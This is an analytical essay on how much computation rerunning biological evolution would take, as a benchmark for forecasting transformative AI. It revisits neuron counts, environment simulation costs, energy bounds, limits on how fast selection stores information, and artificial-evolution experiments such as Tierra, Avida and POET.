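| Group | Animals | Neurons each | Total neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil nematodes | 4.4 × 10^20 | 302 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Sea-floor nematodes and similar animals | 9 × 10^19 | 302 | 3 × 10^22 |
| Mites and springtails | 9.5 × 10^18 | 5,800 | 5.5 × 10^22 |
| Other soil arthropods | Up to 5 × 10^17 | 100,000 | Up to 5 × 10^22 |
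| Fish | Up to about 3 × 10^16 | About 5 million for a small fish | 4 × 10^22 to 1.4 × 10^23 |
| All of these | | | About 3 to 4 × 10^23 |

This total is about thirty times lower than Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25. Roughly a factor of ten comes from their overestimate of the neurons in arthropod brains, and the rest comes from their overestimate for other animals. The new total is very close to the 3 × 10^23 neurons implied by Cotra's estimate, though she assumes a population consisting entirely of worms.

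### How long have there been this many neurons?

These counts are all of animals alive now, and applying them to the past assumes that life has always been about this abundant. That assumption cannot hold for soil animals. Van den Hoogen and colleagues found that soil with more organic carbon tends to contain more nematodes, and there would have been little such soil before plants spread over the land. Insects evolved only about 470 million years ago, around the same time as land plants.

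Ray made two estimates that allow for changes in the number of neurons over time. The lower one, about 1.1 × 10^32 neuron-years, assumes that neurons reached roughly today's numbers when insects evolved and leaves out all earlier neurons. The higher one, 6.8 × 10^32 neuron-years, starts about 540 million years ago, when many groups of animals appeared in a short time, and assumes that the number of neurons has risen and fallen with the total mass of multicellular life.

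Shulman and Bostrom's estimate of 10^34 neuron-years is 15 to 90 times higher than Ray's two estimates. Cotra's inputs imply about 10^32, close to Ray's lower estimate. A constant population of 3 to 4 × 10^23 neurons over the full 600 million years gives about 2 × 10^32, which is between Ray's two estimates. The starting date therefore makes only a small difference, since even moving it from a billion years ago to 470 million years ago reduces the total by slightly more than half.

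Human brains account for a small share of the computation under the same approach. Ray uses an estimate that 1.07 × 10^11 people have ever lived and assumes they lived thirty years on average. At Carlsmith's median of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, all human brains together have done about 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of Cotra's total for evolution.

### Which input matters most?

The next table combines five values for compute per neuron with the three neuron counts. The updated count is 3.5 × 10^23 neurons for 600 million years. All figures are total FLOP.

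| Cost per neuron | Shulman and Bostrom's count | Cotra's count | Updated count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 FLOP/s (most abstract model) | 3 × 10^41 | 3 × 10^39 | 7 × 10^39 |
| 33 FLOP/s (Cotra's worm) | 10^43 | 10^41 | 2 × 10^41 |
| 1,000 FLOP/s (very simple model) | 3 × 10^44 | 3 × 10^42 | 7 × 10^42 |
| 1.2 million FLOP/s (Hodgkin-Huxley) | 4 × 10^47 | 4 × 10^45 | 8 × 10^45 |
| 10^10 FLOP/s (most detailed model) | 3 × 10^51 | 3 × 10^49 | 7 × 10^49 |

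The compute assumed per neuron changes the total by ten orders of magnitude, while the choice of count changes it by no more than two. Even if biologists corrected every population in the calculation, the total would still depend mainly on how much detail a simulated neuron needs.

With the updated count, the total is about 2 × 10^41 FLOP if every neuron has as few synapses as a worm's and so needs as little compute, which is close to Cotra's figure of 10^41. That assumption is doubtful, because more than half of the neurons may belong to arthropods and fish. If their neurons have as many synapses as human ones, and so need 12,000 FLOP/s each, the total rises to between 3 × 10^43 and 5 × 10^43 FLOP, and worms contribute less than 1% of it. The truth is probably somewhere in between. A good count of the synapses in a mite, a springtail and a small fish would narrow that range more than another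 survey of how many worms live in the soil.

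## How much more would it cost to simulate bodies and environments?

Animals evolved in a world that already existed, but a simulation has to compute that world. Before a program can work out what a worm's neurons do, it needs to know what the worm touches and smells. It then has to work out where the worm's muscles take it and whether it finds food there. The estimate of 10^41 FLOP covers only the computation for the neurons.

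Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that Cotra counted only part of evolution's computation, leaving out the environment. A program training AlphaGo has to keep track of the board as well as run the network. Updating a Go board takes almost no computation, but simulating a planet could take a great deal. Sempere accepts that rerunning evolution, or using as much computation as it did, would probably produce something as intelligent as humans. He thinks Cotra's estimate of that computation could be too low by many orders of magnitude, but does not know how many.

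### One world, or one for every worm?

Sempere gives two computing speeds as rough reference points for simulating an environment. The recommended hardware for Minecraft, a video game set in a world made of blocks, runs at about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. A supercomputer built for weather forecasting runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and simulating everything below the atmosphere would take more.

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected the main criticisms of Cotra's estimate and tried to estimate how much each would change it. They calculated the total compute for Sempere's examples, using an older computer for the weather, the Earth Simulator, with a peak speed of 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Running the hardware for 10^16 seconds takes 5 × 10^27 FLOP for Minecraft and 4 × 10^29 FLOP for the weather.

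Those totals, 5 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^29 FLOP, are negligible beside 10^41. They are easy to misread as rates in FLOP/s, which would make them 500 to 40,000 times the 10^25 FLOP/s that Cotra assigns to all animal brains and reverse the conclusion. If anything, the weather total is too high. The Earth Simulator took only 1,518 seconds to simulate a day of weather, so it could simulate a billion years in about 18 million years. Counting the FLOP per simulated day instead lowers the total to about 5 × 10^27, the same as for Minecraft.

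But neither program simulates a world in which 10^21 worms could evolve. The Minecraft figure is for one player's computer, and a weather model has nothing in it for a worm to eat. If each animal needs its own share of computation for its body and surroundings, the extra cost is:

*extra FLOP = animals alive at a typical moment × FLOP/s per animal for body and surroundings × seconds*

Cotra assumes 10^21 animals and 10^16 seconds, so each extra FLOP/s per animal adds 10^37 FLOP to her total. The total would double if simulating each worm's body and surroundings took 10,000 FLOP/s, as much as she allows for its brain. Giving every worm the computing power of a Minecraft player's machine would add 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

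One commenter on Sempere's post divided the computation by area instead. If the neurons take 10^25 FLOP/s, another 4 × 10^24 for the environment makes little difference to the total. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so this would give each ten-metre square nearly 10^12 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of a high-end graphics card. The commenter thought this was probably enough for a detailed physical simulation, especially if the program used less computation on empty areas.

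At Cotra's numbers, each ten-metre square contains 200 million worms, so one graphics card per square leaves about 4,000 FLOP/s for each worm's body, the soil around it and its contact with its neighbours. The commenter recognised the problem and estimated that a modest graphics card for every worm, at 10^11 FLOP/s, would add seven orders of magnitude, but doubted that the worms mattered much. The compute from one card per square would give ten billion human-sized animals 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, enough for nearly photorealistic surroundings.

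How much the environment adds to the total compute therefore depends on the size of the brains in it. An environment that takes 10^12 FLOP/s needs a thousandth as much compute as a human brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, but a hundred million times as much as a worm's brain. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is entirely for simulating worms, whose neurons probably take less compute than their environment. Leaving out the worms to save compute on environments would also remove most of the 10^41.

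Sempere had practical doubts about dividing the world into squares, because animals and objects cross from one square to the next, and a program that skips empty areas still has to keep them consistent with everything else. The commenter also conceded that even a large enough computer might take decades to finish, because its parts would have to keep waiting for one another.

The table compares these possibilities over 10^16 seconds, together with a molecular simulation.

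| What the computer simulates | FLOP/s | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, for one player | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^27 |
| Weather, on Sempere's supercomputer | 6 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^32 |
| Surroundings, at 10^12 FLOP/s per ten-metre square | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^40 |
| Animal brains only (Cotra) | 10^25 | 10^41 |
| Surroundings, at 10^11 FLOP/s per worm | 10^32 | 10^48 |
| 10^44 atoms, at 1 FLOP/s each | 10^44 | 10^60 |

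### Bodies and possible brains

Jennifer Lin reviewed Cotra's forecast in 2022 and listed three things that a rerun of evolution would need besides neurons. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise her review, they are:

- an environment complex enough to imitate the Earth during evolution
- a space of possible brain designs that resembles the one evolution searched
- a way to connect those brains to the environment, for example through simulated bodies with senses and limbs.

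Lin did not expect simulating the environment to delay transformative AI, given what virtual reality could already do. But she thought it could account for a significant fraction of the computation needed to rerun evolution, though she gave no figure.

The computation needed to search the space of brain designs is harder to estimate. Programmers have to decide which features of a brain a mutation can change, and Lin thought that evolution searched a much larger space than AI researchers knew how to specify in 2020. Brains have elaborate feedback connections, for example, and their structure changes during an animal's life. If programmers define the space too narrowly, it may contain no human-like intelligence, and more computation wouldn't help, but a space that is too broad may be impossible to search even with far more than 10^41 FLOP.

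Lin suggested measuring the space and then calculating how much compute various search methods would need, with an exhaustive search as the upper limit. This can't be done until someone specifies the space. Her objection is therefore partly about missing knowledge, which more compute would not supply.

### Simulating molecules

A blogger known as Meanderingmoose argued that counting neurons is the wrong approach. Neurons have a special role in individual learning, which changes the brain, but evolution changes DNA, and whether a piece of DNA spreads depends on the whole animal and its surroundings. On this view, a heart or a gut matters as much as a brain, and a true upper bound on the compute has to include everything down to the molecules.

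The calculation assumes 10^28 atoms per person and 10^10 people, then multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment. At 1 FLOP/s per atom for 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^60 FLOP. The blog post gives 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt correct.

Even 10^60 operations would be far too few to simulate the environment atom by atom. The calculation includes only a millionth of the Earth's atoms, which number about 10^50. It also assumes one operation per atom per second, which is too few by at least fifteen orders of magnitude because molecular simulations usually advance in steps of around a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds). Ahuja and Schmidt add that the compute required grows faster than the number of atoms, since atoms affect one another.

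Selection does act on whole animals, as the argument says, but that doesn't mean a simulation has to model atoms. Selection depends on which animals survive and reproduce, and a program might predict that well enough with a simple rule for how much energy an animal gets from its food. Digestion couldn't evolve under such a rule, which may or may not matter for intelligence. Some of the biology that simple rules like this would replace also processes information. The immune system, for example, learns to recognise infections. Meanderingmoose did not expect AI developers to need 10^60 or 10^70 FLOP, because they can study human brains, and took the figure mainly as a reason to be less certain about when transformative AI will arrive.

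### How much computation could sunlight pay for?

Another approach avoids choosing a level of detail. The researcher Ege Erdil asked how much computation the Earth's energy supply could have supported. His calculation uses the Landauer limit, the least energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information:

*E = kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 kelvin, about the temperature of the Earth's surface, the limit is roughly 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. Ahuja and Schmidt report the figures that Erdil used:

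1. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, or 4 × 10^33 joules over a billion years.
2. At the Landauer limit, that energy could erase about 10^54 bits.
3. Evolution probably needed 100 to 1,000 erasures for the equivalent of one FLOP, which leaves 10^51 to 10^52 FLOP.
4. Real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times more energy than the limit, which leaves 10^46 to 10^48.
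5. Only a hundredth to a thousandth of the energy went into evolution, which leaves 10^43 to 10^46.

Erdil settled on 10^45 FLOP. The energy supply is known fairly well, but the reductions that bring 10^54 down to 10^45 are rough judgements. Ahuja and Schmidt also point out that it is unclear which natural processes count as information processing.

Artificial computers are much further from the limit. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) gives a theoretical minimum of about 10^-19 joules for a 32-bit operation, while the latest graphics chips use about 10^-11. At the chips' efficiency, 10^41 FLOP would take 10^30 joules, or about 250,000 years of the Earth's energy budget.

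The Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, compares the computation in the entire biosphere with the sunlight reaching the Earth, and estimates that the biosphere computes orders of magnitude more efficiently than current supercomputers. Much of that computation must happen in cells that aren't neurons, which supports Meanderingmoose's point that counting neurons leaves out a lot of what life does.

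#### A lower bound that doesn't add up

Ahuja and Schmidt wanted a tighter bound than Erdil's. Most sunlight powers no computation, so they assumed that the average joule reaching the Earth supports less computation than a joule used by a person. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the energy available by the energy a human uses per FLOP. One version counts all the energy in a person's food, and the other counts only the energy used by the brain. Their upper bounds are about 2 × 10^40 FLOP using food energy and 6 × 10^40 using brain energy, both below Cotra's 10^41. Their best guesses are about 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37.

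These results do not follow from the method as described. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 100 watts. If the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, that is 10^-13 joules per FLOP. Dividing a billion years of the Earth's energy by this figure gives 4 × 10^46 FLOP. Counting only the brain's own power use, about 20 watts, gives 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Both totals are more than a million times the published upper bounds.

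Both best guesses are consistent with an energy supply of about 1.7 × 10^24 joules, which is less than the Earth receives in one year. Ahuja and Schmidt may not have multiplied an annual figure by the number of years, or they may have assumed that only about a billionth of the energy went into computation. Either way, 2 × 10^40 FLOP is not an upper bound on the computation that all that sunlight could have supported. Applying Erdil's allowance for unused energy to the corrected totals gives between 4 × 10^43 and 2 × 10^45 FLOP, which overlaps with his own range. Ahuja and Schmidt published the report as a draft and warned that they might not have fully checked it.

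Even if Erdil's energy bound correctly limits how much computing nature did, it doesn't limit how much computing a programmer would need to simulate nature, which is Sempere's question. A computer needs a great many operations to predict where a river's water goes, though the river itself does no arithmetic. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge that simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself. For instance, the 10^60 FLOP for a molecular simulation is a million times more than the 10^54 bit erasures that the Earth's energy could power at the Landauer limit.

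### How simple could the world be?

Shulman and Bostrom allow that an abstract environment that needs much less computation than a copy of the Earth might be enough, and so does Cotra. She expected the AI being trained to use most of the computation. Text and images take almost no computation to supply, and she thought some mathematical environments could take little computation to run but be rich enough to support very intelligent agents. As she understood it, even a video game used only about as much computation as the AI playing it.

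If that ratio held for evolution, simulating the environment would only double the 10^41 estimate. Sempere quotes Misha Yagudin, who discussed the objection with him, as saying that an extra 10% is within the model's precision, a tenfold error is a mistake, and a factor of 10^10 is a disaster. A doubling is small when estimates of compute per neuron span ten orders of magnitude.

The video-game comparison is weak evidence about the compute needed to simulate a world of worms, because the game's AI is a much larger network than a worm's brain. Text is limited as a substitute for a simulated environment because it does not respond when a learner tries something, and a recording that could respond would need an entry for every possible action. Humans also had to evolve before they could write, so a simulation that starts with human writing would not replicate evolution, though it may be a good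 way to build AI.

Simulated environments are more likely to need little compute if most of the challenges an animal faces come from other animals. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself on a very simple board, and its opponent improved whenever it did. Similarly, rivals, predators and prey make an animal's life complicated, and the estimate of 10^41 FLOP already includes their brains. It leaves out their bodies, as well as the plants and microbes that evolved alongside them.

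Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours looking for the simplest adequate environment and did not find a reliable answer. They considered including only the detail that animals can sense, but that would leave out microbes, which have strongly influenced animal evolution. A smaller planet would require less computation, but it would have a narrower range of habitats and fewer animals, and therefore fewer mutations. Skipping quiet periods of evolutionary history would save more computation, but it is unclear which periods could be skipped safely.

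They also noticed that simplifying the world weakens the case for using evolution as a bound. Evolution has worked once on the full Earth, and nobody knows whether it would work in a smaller or cruder world. Simulating the full Earth would avoid this uncertainty, but it would take more compute than anyone could supply.

Sempere suggests finding the least detailed world in which intelligence could still evolve, then calculating how much compute it would take to run. Researchers could start by evolving the same kind of animal in worlds with different levels of detail and checking when added detail stops improving its abilities, though no simulated world has yet produced anything near human intelligence. Cotra's figure roughly holds if simulating a worm's body and surroundings takes no more than about 10,000 FLOP/s, but it is seven orders of magnitude too low if each worm needs even a modest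 graphics card.

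## How much of evolution's work could an engineer skip?

A faithful rerun of evolution would repeat its waste. Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal leave offspring, and much of that is no use to an engineer who only wants intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom therefore regard their totals as conservative and expect an engineer to need far less computation. The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on these savings, which they think may need to reach thirty orders of magnitude.

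### Waste in natural selection

Intelligence is only one of many traits that help animals survive, but a programmer could score simulated animals on it alone. In nature, selection also drives contests such as the one between immune systems and parasites, in which both sides keep changing and neither gains a lasting advantage. Even when intelligence is useful, it may not spread, because a better brain can use more energy or take longer to mature. In dangerous surroundings, an animal that will probably die young has little time to benefit from learning, so genes for better learning spread slowly, and this delays any later improvements that build on them. A programmer could let simulated animals have large brains without extra food and keep them alive long enough to learn.

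Natural selection can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a very different design would be better. Shulman and Bostrom expect programmers to notice this and help the search escape, perhaps by allowing more experimentation or by setting intelligence tests that get harder in small steps. Natural selection also doesn't exploit similarities between the effects of different mutations. Mutations that have always been fatal keep recurring in nature, whereas a program could keep a record of what failed.

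Some of these savings are smaller than they look, because the milestone counts only the activity of neurons. An embryo that dies before it grows a brain adds almost nothing to the total, so avoiding fatal mutations would save little. Skipping the evolution of the molecules that power cells would also save little, because most of it happened before the first neurons and the milestone already leaves it out. Better-aimed selection saves computation mainly by reducing the number of generations. For example, if a tenth of all selection acted on the brain, aiming all of it at the brain would make the search about ten times shorter.

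Shorter tests might save more computation. Shulman and Bostrom think a program could judge an animal's competence with far fewer operations than its brain performs over a lifetime. Replacing an eighteen-year human childhood with a one-hour exam would cut the computation by a factor of about 160,000. But the exam would mostly measure what the candidate could do at birth, and people learn most of what they know over many years. A search that relied on such tests might produce candidates with excellent instincts but little ability to learn.

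The largest of the total savings that Shulman and Bostrom thought possible (5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude) is hard to believe. By their inputs, rerunning evolution would take about as much computation as 6 × 10^21 human brains perform during childhood. Saving five orders of magnitude leaves 6 × 10^16 childhoods and saving ten leaves 6 × 10^11, but saving 25 leaves less than four days of a single human brain. That is too little to raise one candidate, let alone compare several, unless the search found something that needs far less computation than a brain.

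### Whose brains should count?

The milestone includes every animal with neurons, and most of them are not human ancestors. The nematodes in today's soil, for example, are very distant cousins of ours. A programmer who knew that humans descended from fish, early mammals and apes could leave out all other lineages, though each stage would still need a whole population, because selection requires some individuals to reproduce more than others.

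As an illustration, suppose that the population ancestral to humans usually had 10^7 members, each with a brain that did 10^9 FLOP/s. That is a millionth of Carlsmith's median for a human brain. Over Cotra's 10^16 seconds, the total is:

*10^7 individuals × 10^9 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^32 FLOP*

This total is nine orders of magnitude below Cotra's 10^41, but it is probably too low, because the largest brains evolved last and account for much of the computation. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) cites an estimate that early *Homo sapiens* had a breeding population of about 10,000. If 10,000 people with modern brains had lived throughout the last two million years, their brains would have done 6 × 10^32 FLOP, six times the illustration's total for the entire ancestral line. Raising the average to 10^12 FLOP/s per ancestor brings the total to 10^35, still a million times less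 than Cotra's figure.

The problem with counting only our ancestors is that an engineer could not know in advance which lineage would succeed. According to Shulman and Bostrom, humans, octopuses and nematodes all descend from a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Someone watching its descendants diverge would have had no obvious way to tell which branch would eventually produce people, so a programmer who simulated only one branch could easily have chosen one that led only to worms.

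The programmer could instead simulate many branches and drop the ones that looked unpromising. With 10^41 FLOP, the programmer could simulate a billion lineages of the size in the illustration, far more than the number of animal species alive today. So even a search without hindsight could need less compute than simulating the whole biosphere. But dropping branches early is risky. A hundred million years ago, most mammals were small animals living among dinosaurs, and a programmer might well have dropped them. The other lineages also supplied the food, predators and rivals that our ancestors adapted to, so removing them would change the environment our ancestors evolved in.

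### Starting later

Programmers could also skip the early part of evolution and begin with animals they had designed themselves. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, describes this as a trade-off. Simple organisms are easier to design, but they take longer to evolve into something intelligent. Hannun looks for the starting point *S* that minimises the sum of two costs:

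*C(S) + T(S)*

*C* is the complexity of the most advanced organism at that point, and *T* is the time evolution then took to reach human intelligence. Hannun's answer is roughly when the first large multicellular organisms appeared, about 3.5 billion years after the Earth formed. These organisms were still fairly simple, and human intelligence followed comparatively soon. The result depends on Hannun's own judgement of the complexity curve and on how *C* and *T* are scaled against each other.

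This starting point comes before the first neurons, so it would save no computation on the brain-evolution milestone. Starting later saves some, but surprisingly little if the simulation still includes the rest of the animal kingdom. Cotra assumes a constant population of worms throughout, so skipping the first half of the period only halves the total. Skipping the first 99% and starting with apes reduces the total from 10^41 to 10^39 FLOP.

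A programmer who started the simulation with apes would have to supply an ape brain, which may be most of the problem. Worden estimates that humans share about 99% of their brain design with other primates. If that is right, someone who could program an ape brain would already have nearly all of the design the search was meant to find.

### How fast can selection store information?

Worden's figure comes from a calculation of how much design information natural selection can put into a species. The size of the human genome sets an upper limit. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, give its length as about 3 × 10^9 base pairs. Each base pair is one of four possibilities and holds at most two bits, so the genome holds at most about 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. The useful content must be much smaller, since much of the sequence is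 to some degree random. Even genes carry less information than they could. A commenter in *Surely the cumulative power of natural selection is beyond human intelligence?* points out that three bases could carry six bits but only choose between twenty amino acids and a stop signal, which takes 4.4 bits.

The argument for a speed limit on natural selection starts from the number of offspring that die or fail to reproduce. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, gives the example of two parents with sixteen children, of whom two reproduce if the population is stable. Selecting one child in eight provides three bits of information, because it halves the possibilities three times. Yudkowsky put the selection pressure on mammals at roughly one bit per generation. Some of that pressure is needed to remove new mutations, and he calculated that selection could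 protect only about 25 megabytes of meaningful human DNA. He later added that computer simulations had failed to match the limit.

Worden derived a more careful version in 1995. He measures the information expressed in a species' bodies and behaviour, which he calls genetic information in the phenotype. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection makes all of them blue, the species gains one bit. His limit on the long-term gain, where *n* is the average number of offspring per pair, is:

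*bits per generation < log₂(n/2)*

All of an animal's traits share this gain. Worden supposes for illustration that a tenth of a bit per generation goes to the brain. Over about 100 million generations of animals with brains, that comes to 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, which he treats as a rough upper limit on the design complexity of any animal brain. At the same rate, if a generation lasts 20 to 25 years, the last two million years of human evolution would have added only about a kilobyte.

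#### The effect of sex

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different conclusion in 1999, and later included it in a textbook chapter called *Why Have Sex?*. In his model, a genome has *G* positions, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation and the less fit half dies. The population gains at most about one bit per generation without sex, and on the order of √*G* bits with it.

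The square root comes from the variation between animals. If each of the *G* positions starts at random, the number of good ones has an average of *G*/2 and a standard deviation of √*G*/2. Removing the bottom half of the population raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√*G*. Mixing the survivors' genes then creates a new spread of about the same width, so the next generation can make a similar gain. With 10^8 positions, the gain is about 4,000 bits per generation. Without sex, most offspring are near-copies of their parents, and the population has to wait for mutations to supply new variation.

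Worden thinks we can't learn anything about living species from this model because it is too unrealistic. It measures fitness by adding up good positions, which assumes that each one helps regardless of the others. Worden argues that fitness is more like a product, where a single zero makes the result zero. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if any one enzyme is missing, and brains are similar, since the right cells have to connect in the right way.

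This is a strong objection to MacKay's model as a description of brains, but it does not rescue the limit of one bit. Hledík and colleagues proved a more general bound that does not require fitness to be additive:

*gain in information per generation ≤ k × N × C*

*N* is the population size, and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 where selection acts on both parents. *C* measures how unequally individuals reproduce, and equals one bit when half of them produce all the offspring, in equal shares. The bound is a factor of *N* higher than the early limits. A population can approach it only when selection is weak at each position in the genome and information builds up across many positions at once. Strong selection on a single gene can yield as little as one bit per unit of *C*, which is why the early limits were so much lower.

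Hledík and colleagues calculate that a population of 10,000 could in theory accumulate 6 × 10^8 bits, a tenth of the human genome's capacity, in about a million generations. They doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and some probably reversed earlier gains. Their result still means that Worden's 10 million bits is not a secure upper limit on the information in a brain's design.

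Neither limit necessarily applies to a programmer in the same way. *No Speed Limit For Evolution* objects that Worden's limit grows with the logarithm of the selection pressure, and that selection pressure has no narrow bound in theory. A programmer could generate a million candidates and keep one. That would yield about twenty bits in a single generation, but it would take a million tests.

### Why a small design can take a long search

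Hledík and colleagues note that users of genetic algorithms often measure computing effort by the number of fitness tests, which is the *N* in their bound. Dividing the bound by *N* shows that one test can contribute at most *k* × *C* bits of information. If half the candidates reproduce and each child has two parents, the limit is two bits per test. A brain design of 10 million bits would then need at least 5 million tests, and one that filled the entire genome would need at least 3 billion.

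If every test is a full human childhood at 10^15 FLOP/s, or 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP, the minimum computation is between 3 × 10^30 and 2 × 10^33 FLOP, at least 50 million times less than Cotra's estimate. This minimum assumes a search in which every test yields as much useful information as possible, and nobody knows how to run one. The difference therefore doesn't show that evolution wasted nearly all of its computation or that a good engineer could save it.

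The number of trials needed to find a design depends on whether its intermediate stages are useful, as well as on how many bits it takes to specify. Worden gives the example of a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify. If the organ is useless until all 40 are right, only about one animal in 10^12 will have it by chance, so it is very unlikely to evolve. If it can evolve in ten useful stages of four bits each, one animal in sixteen will have each new stage by chance, and selection can spread each stage in about 130 generations.

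The computer scientist Eric Baum used a similar comparison to argue that evolution could not have relied on brute force. As Shulman and Bostrom report, he very roughly estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. Trying that many designs at random could find one specified by about 100 to 133 bits. Even the smallest estimates of the information needed to specify a brain are far larger, so most of the path to human brains must have consisted of steps that were useful at the time.

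Shulman and Bostrom point out that Baum considered only one planet, and that evolution might have failed on many others. Even random trials on a trillion trillion planets would add only about 80 bits, too few to replace a gradual path. But they could account for one or two very improbable steps on an otherwise smooth path, and a programmer who did not know where those steps were might have to search for them blindly.

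A genome is also small because it leaves a great deal to development and learning. It does not list the strength of every connection in an adult brain. To find out whether a small change to the genome is an improvement, the program may have to grow a brain and let it learn for years. The cost of each test therefore depends on the brain and its lifetime, however few bits the change involves. (Cotra uses the size of the genome in a separate hypothesis about the size of an AI system.)

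### Kokotajlo's artificial evolution

Daniel Kokotajlo sketched a way to rerun evolution with much less computation in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). He asked what AI researchers could have built in 2020 if their computing power had suddenly grown a trillionfold (12 orders of magnitude, or "OOMs"), enough for a project of about 10^35 FLOP. One of his five scenarios, named Crystal Nights after a short story by Greg Egan, is for people who suspect that existing neural networks lack some essential ingredient. The project would try to evolve that ingredient.

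The researchers build a planet-sized virtual world, with physics better than any video game's but short of full realism, and fill it with simple creatures that have varied bodies and brains. The creatures then evolve for as long as necessary. Kokotajlo accepts Cotra's 10^41 FLOP as the price of doing this nature's way, so the project has to be a million times more efficient than evolution. He suggests several ways to achieve that:

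- Start with advanced creatures, such as large-brained land animals that reproduce sexually. He thinks this could save at least one or two orders of magnitude, because Cotra's average animal has a brain like a worm's.
- Make large brains cheap for the creatures to grow and feed, and give them unnatural advantages, such as passing some of what they have learned directly to their offspring.
- Step in when a species gets stuck or wastes effort on a pointless contest, such as growing ever larger antlers.
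- Select for intelligence directly.

The compute budget is ample if most of it goes to large brains. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, 10^35 FLOP would run three million human-sized brains for a million years. Simulating detailed surroundings might add little to the compute needed for brains this large, but it could easily take more compute than simulating small brains. The plan therefore works best if the researchers can move quickly past the small-brained stages, either by designing good starting creatures or by evolving them with little compute.

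Kokotajlo's reductions in compute are plausible guesses, and they may not multiply together. For instance, starting with large-brained animals and using little compute on worms are largely the same reduction. He doesn't calculate how the individual measures would combine to give a factor of a million.

One reviewer of the post raised a more basic problem, which was that its scenarios describe what researchers would put in but don't establish what they would get out. The reviewer aimed this mainly at two other scenarios, one about engineering simulations and one about a much larger language model, but it also applies to Crystal Nights, because describing a vast artificial evolution does not show that it would produce anything intelligent. Kokotajlo replied that he had written the post to make a trillion-fold increase easier to imagine, and had devoted little of it to arguing that the resulting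 systems would transform the world. He thought the case for that came from extrapolating trends already measured in existing AI systems.

That reply helps the scenarios that enlarge existing systems, but there is no comparable trend from today's artificial creatures to human intelligence. The case for Crystal Nights therefore has to rest on natural evolution, and every shortcut makes the simulation less like the process known to have worked. Someone who thinks intelligence is easy to evolve will see the shortcuts as removing waste, but a sceptic can reply that nobody knows which parts were waste. For example, contests between rivals may have helped make our ancestors clever, even though antler contests look pointless.

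## What have experiments with artificial evolution shown?

Programmers have run evolution on computers since the 1950s, though never at close to the scale of Kokotajlo's virtual world. These experiments are the only direct evidence on whether an evolutionary search keeps producing more capable designs with more computation. They have produced parasites, simulated walkers and short learning algorithms, but nothing close to an animal's general intelligence, and progress has often stopped even though the search continued.

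### Digital organisms

Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a world made of computer memory in which short programs copied themselves. He wrote the first program, which was 80 instructions long, and made the copying slightly unreliable. The programs competed for memory and processor time, with no fitness function. When the memory filled up, the system deleted the oldest programs and those that made the most errors. Parasites soon evolved. They were only 45 instructions long, because they had lost the code for copying themselves and used their neighbours' code instead. Some hosts became resistant, and others evolved to take over the parasites' processor time. But selection mostly favoured fast copying, and no program evolved to do much besides reproduce.

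Avida is a later system that also gives its programs problems to solve. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues gave extra processor time to programs that computed any of nine logic functions, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest was EQU, which compares two binary numbers and outputs a 1 wherever their digits match. The programs had a single logic instruction, NAND, and computing EQU takes at least five NANDs. Out of 50 populations of 3,600 programs each, 23 evolved EQU. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and none evolved it.

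The first programs to perform EQU differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but they also relied on many earlier mutations, some of which were harmful when they appeared. No single simpler function was essential, so programs could evolve EQU in more than one way.

These results support Worden's argument that selection needs intermediate stages that are useful in themselves. They are weaker evidence about intelligence, because the researchers knew in advance which simple functions would help with EQU and could reward them. Nobody has a similar list for the human brain, so in a rerun of evolution the simulated environment would have to make the intermediate stages useful, as the natural environment did.

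### Why progress stops

An Avida population that has evolved all nine logic functions gets no further reward for logic. Researchers call a system open-ended if it keeps producing new and more complex things indefinitely, and they have found such systems very hard to build.

To avoid running out of challenges, POET (2019), by Wang, Lehman and colleagues, evolves the challenges too. It keeps a collection of two-dimensional obstacle courses, each paired with a neural network that controls a two-legged walker. The program changes the courses at random, for example by widening a gap or roughening the ground, and keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also tests each walker on the other courses, and a walker that does better on a course than the one already paired with it takes that walker's place.

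Those moves between courses helped walkers improve. One walker had learned to shuffle across flat ground on its knees, which worked well enough that small changes did not improve it. A descendant that moved to a course with tree stumps had to learn to stand up, and when it moved back, it beat the shufflers. POET also solved some courses that the same training method could not solve when it started from scratch on those courses alone. So a varied world can help a search escape from a local optimum, and a programmer who removed apparently irrelevant species or habitats to save compute might make some of these escapes impossible.

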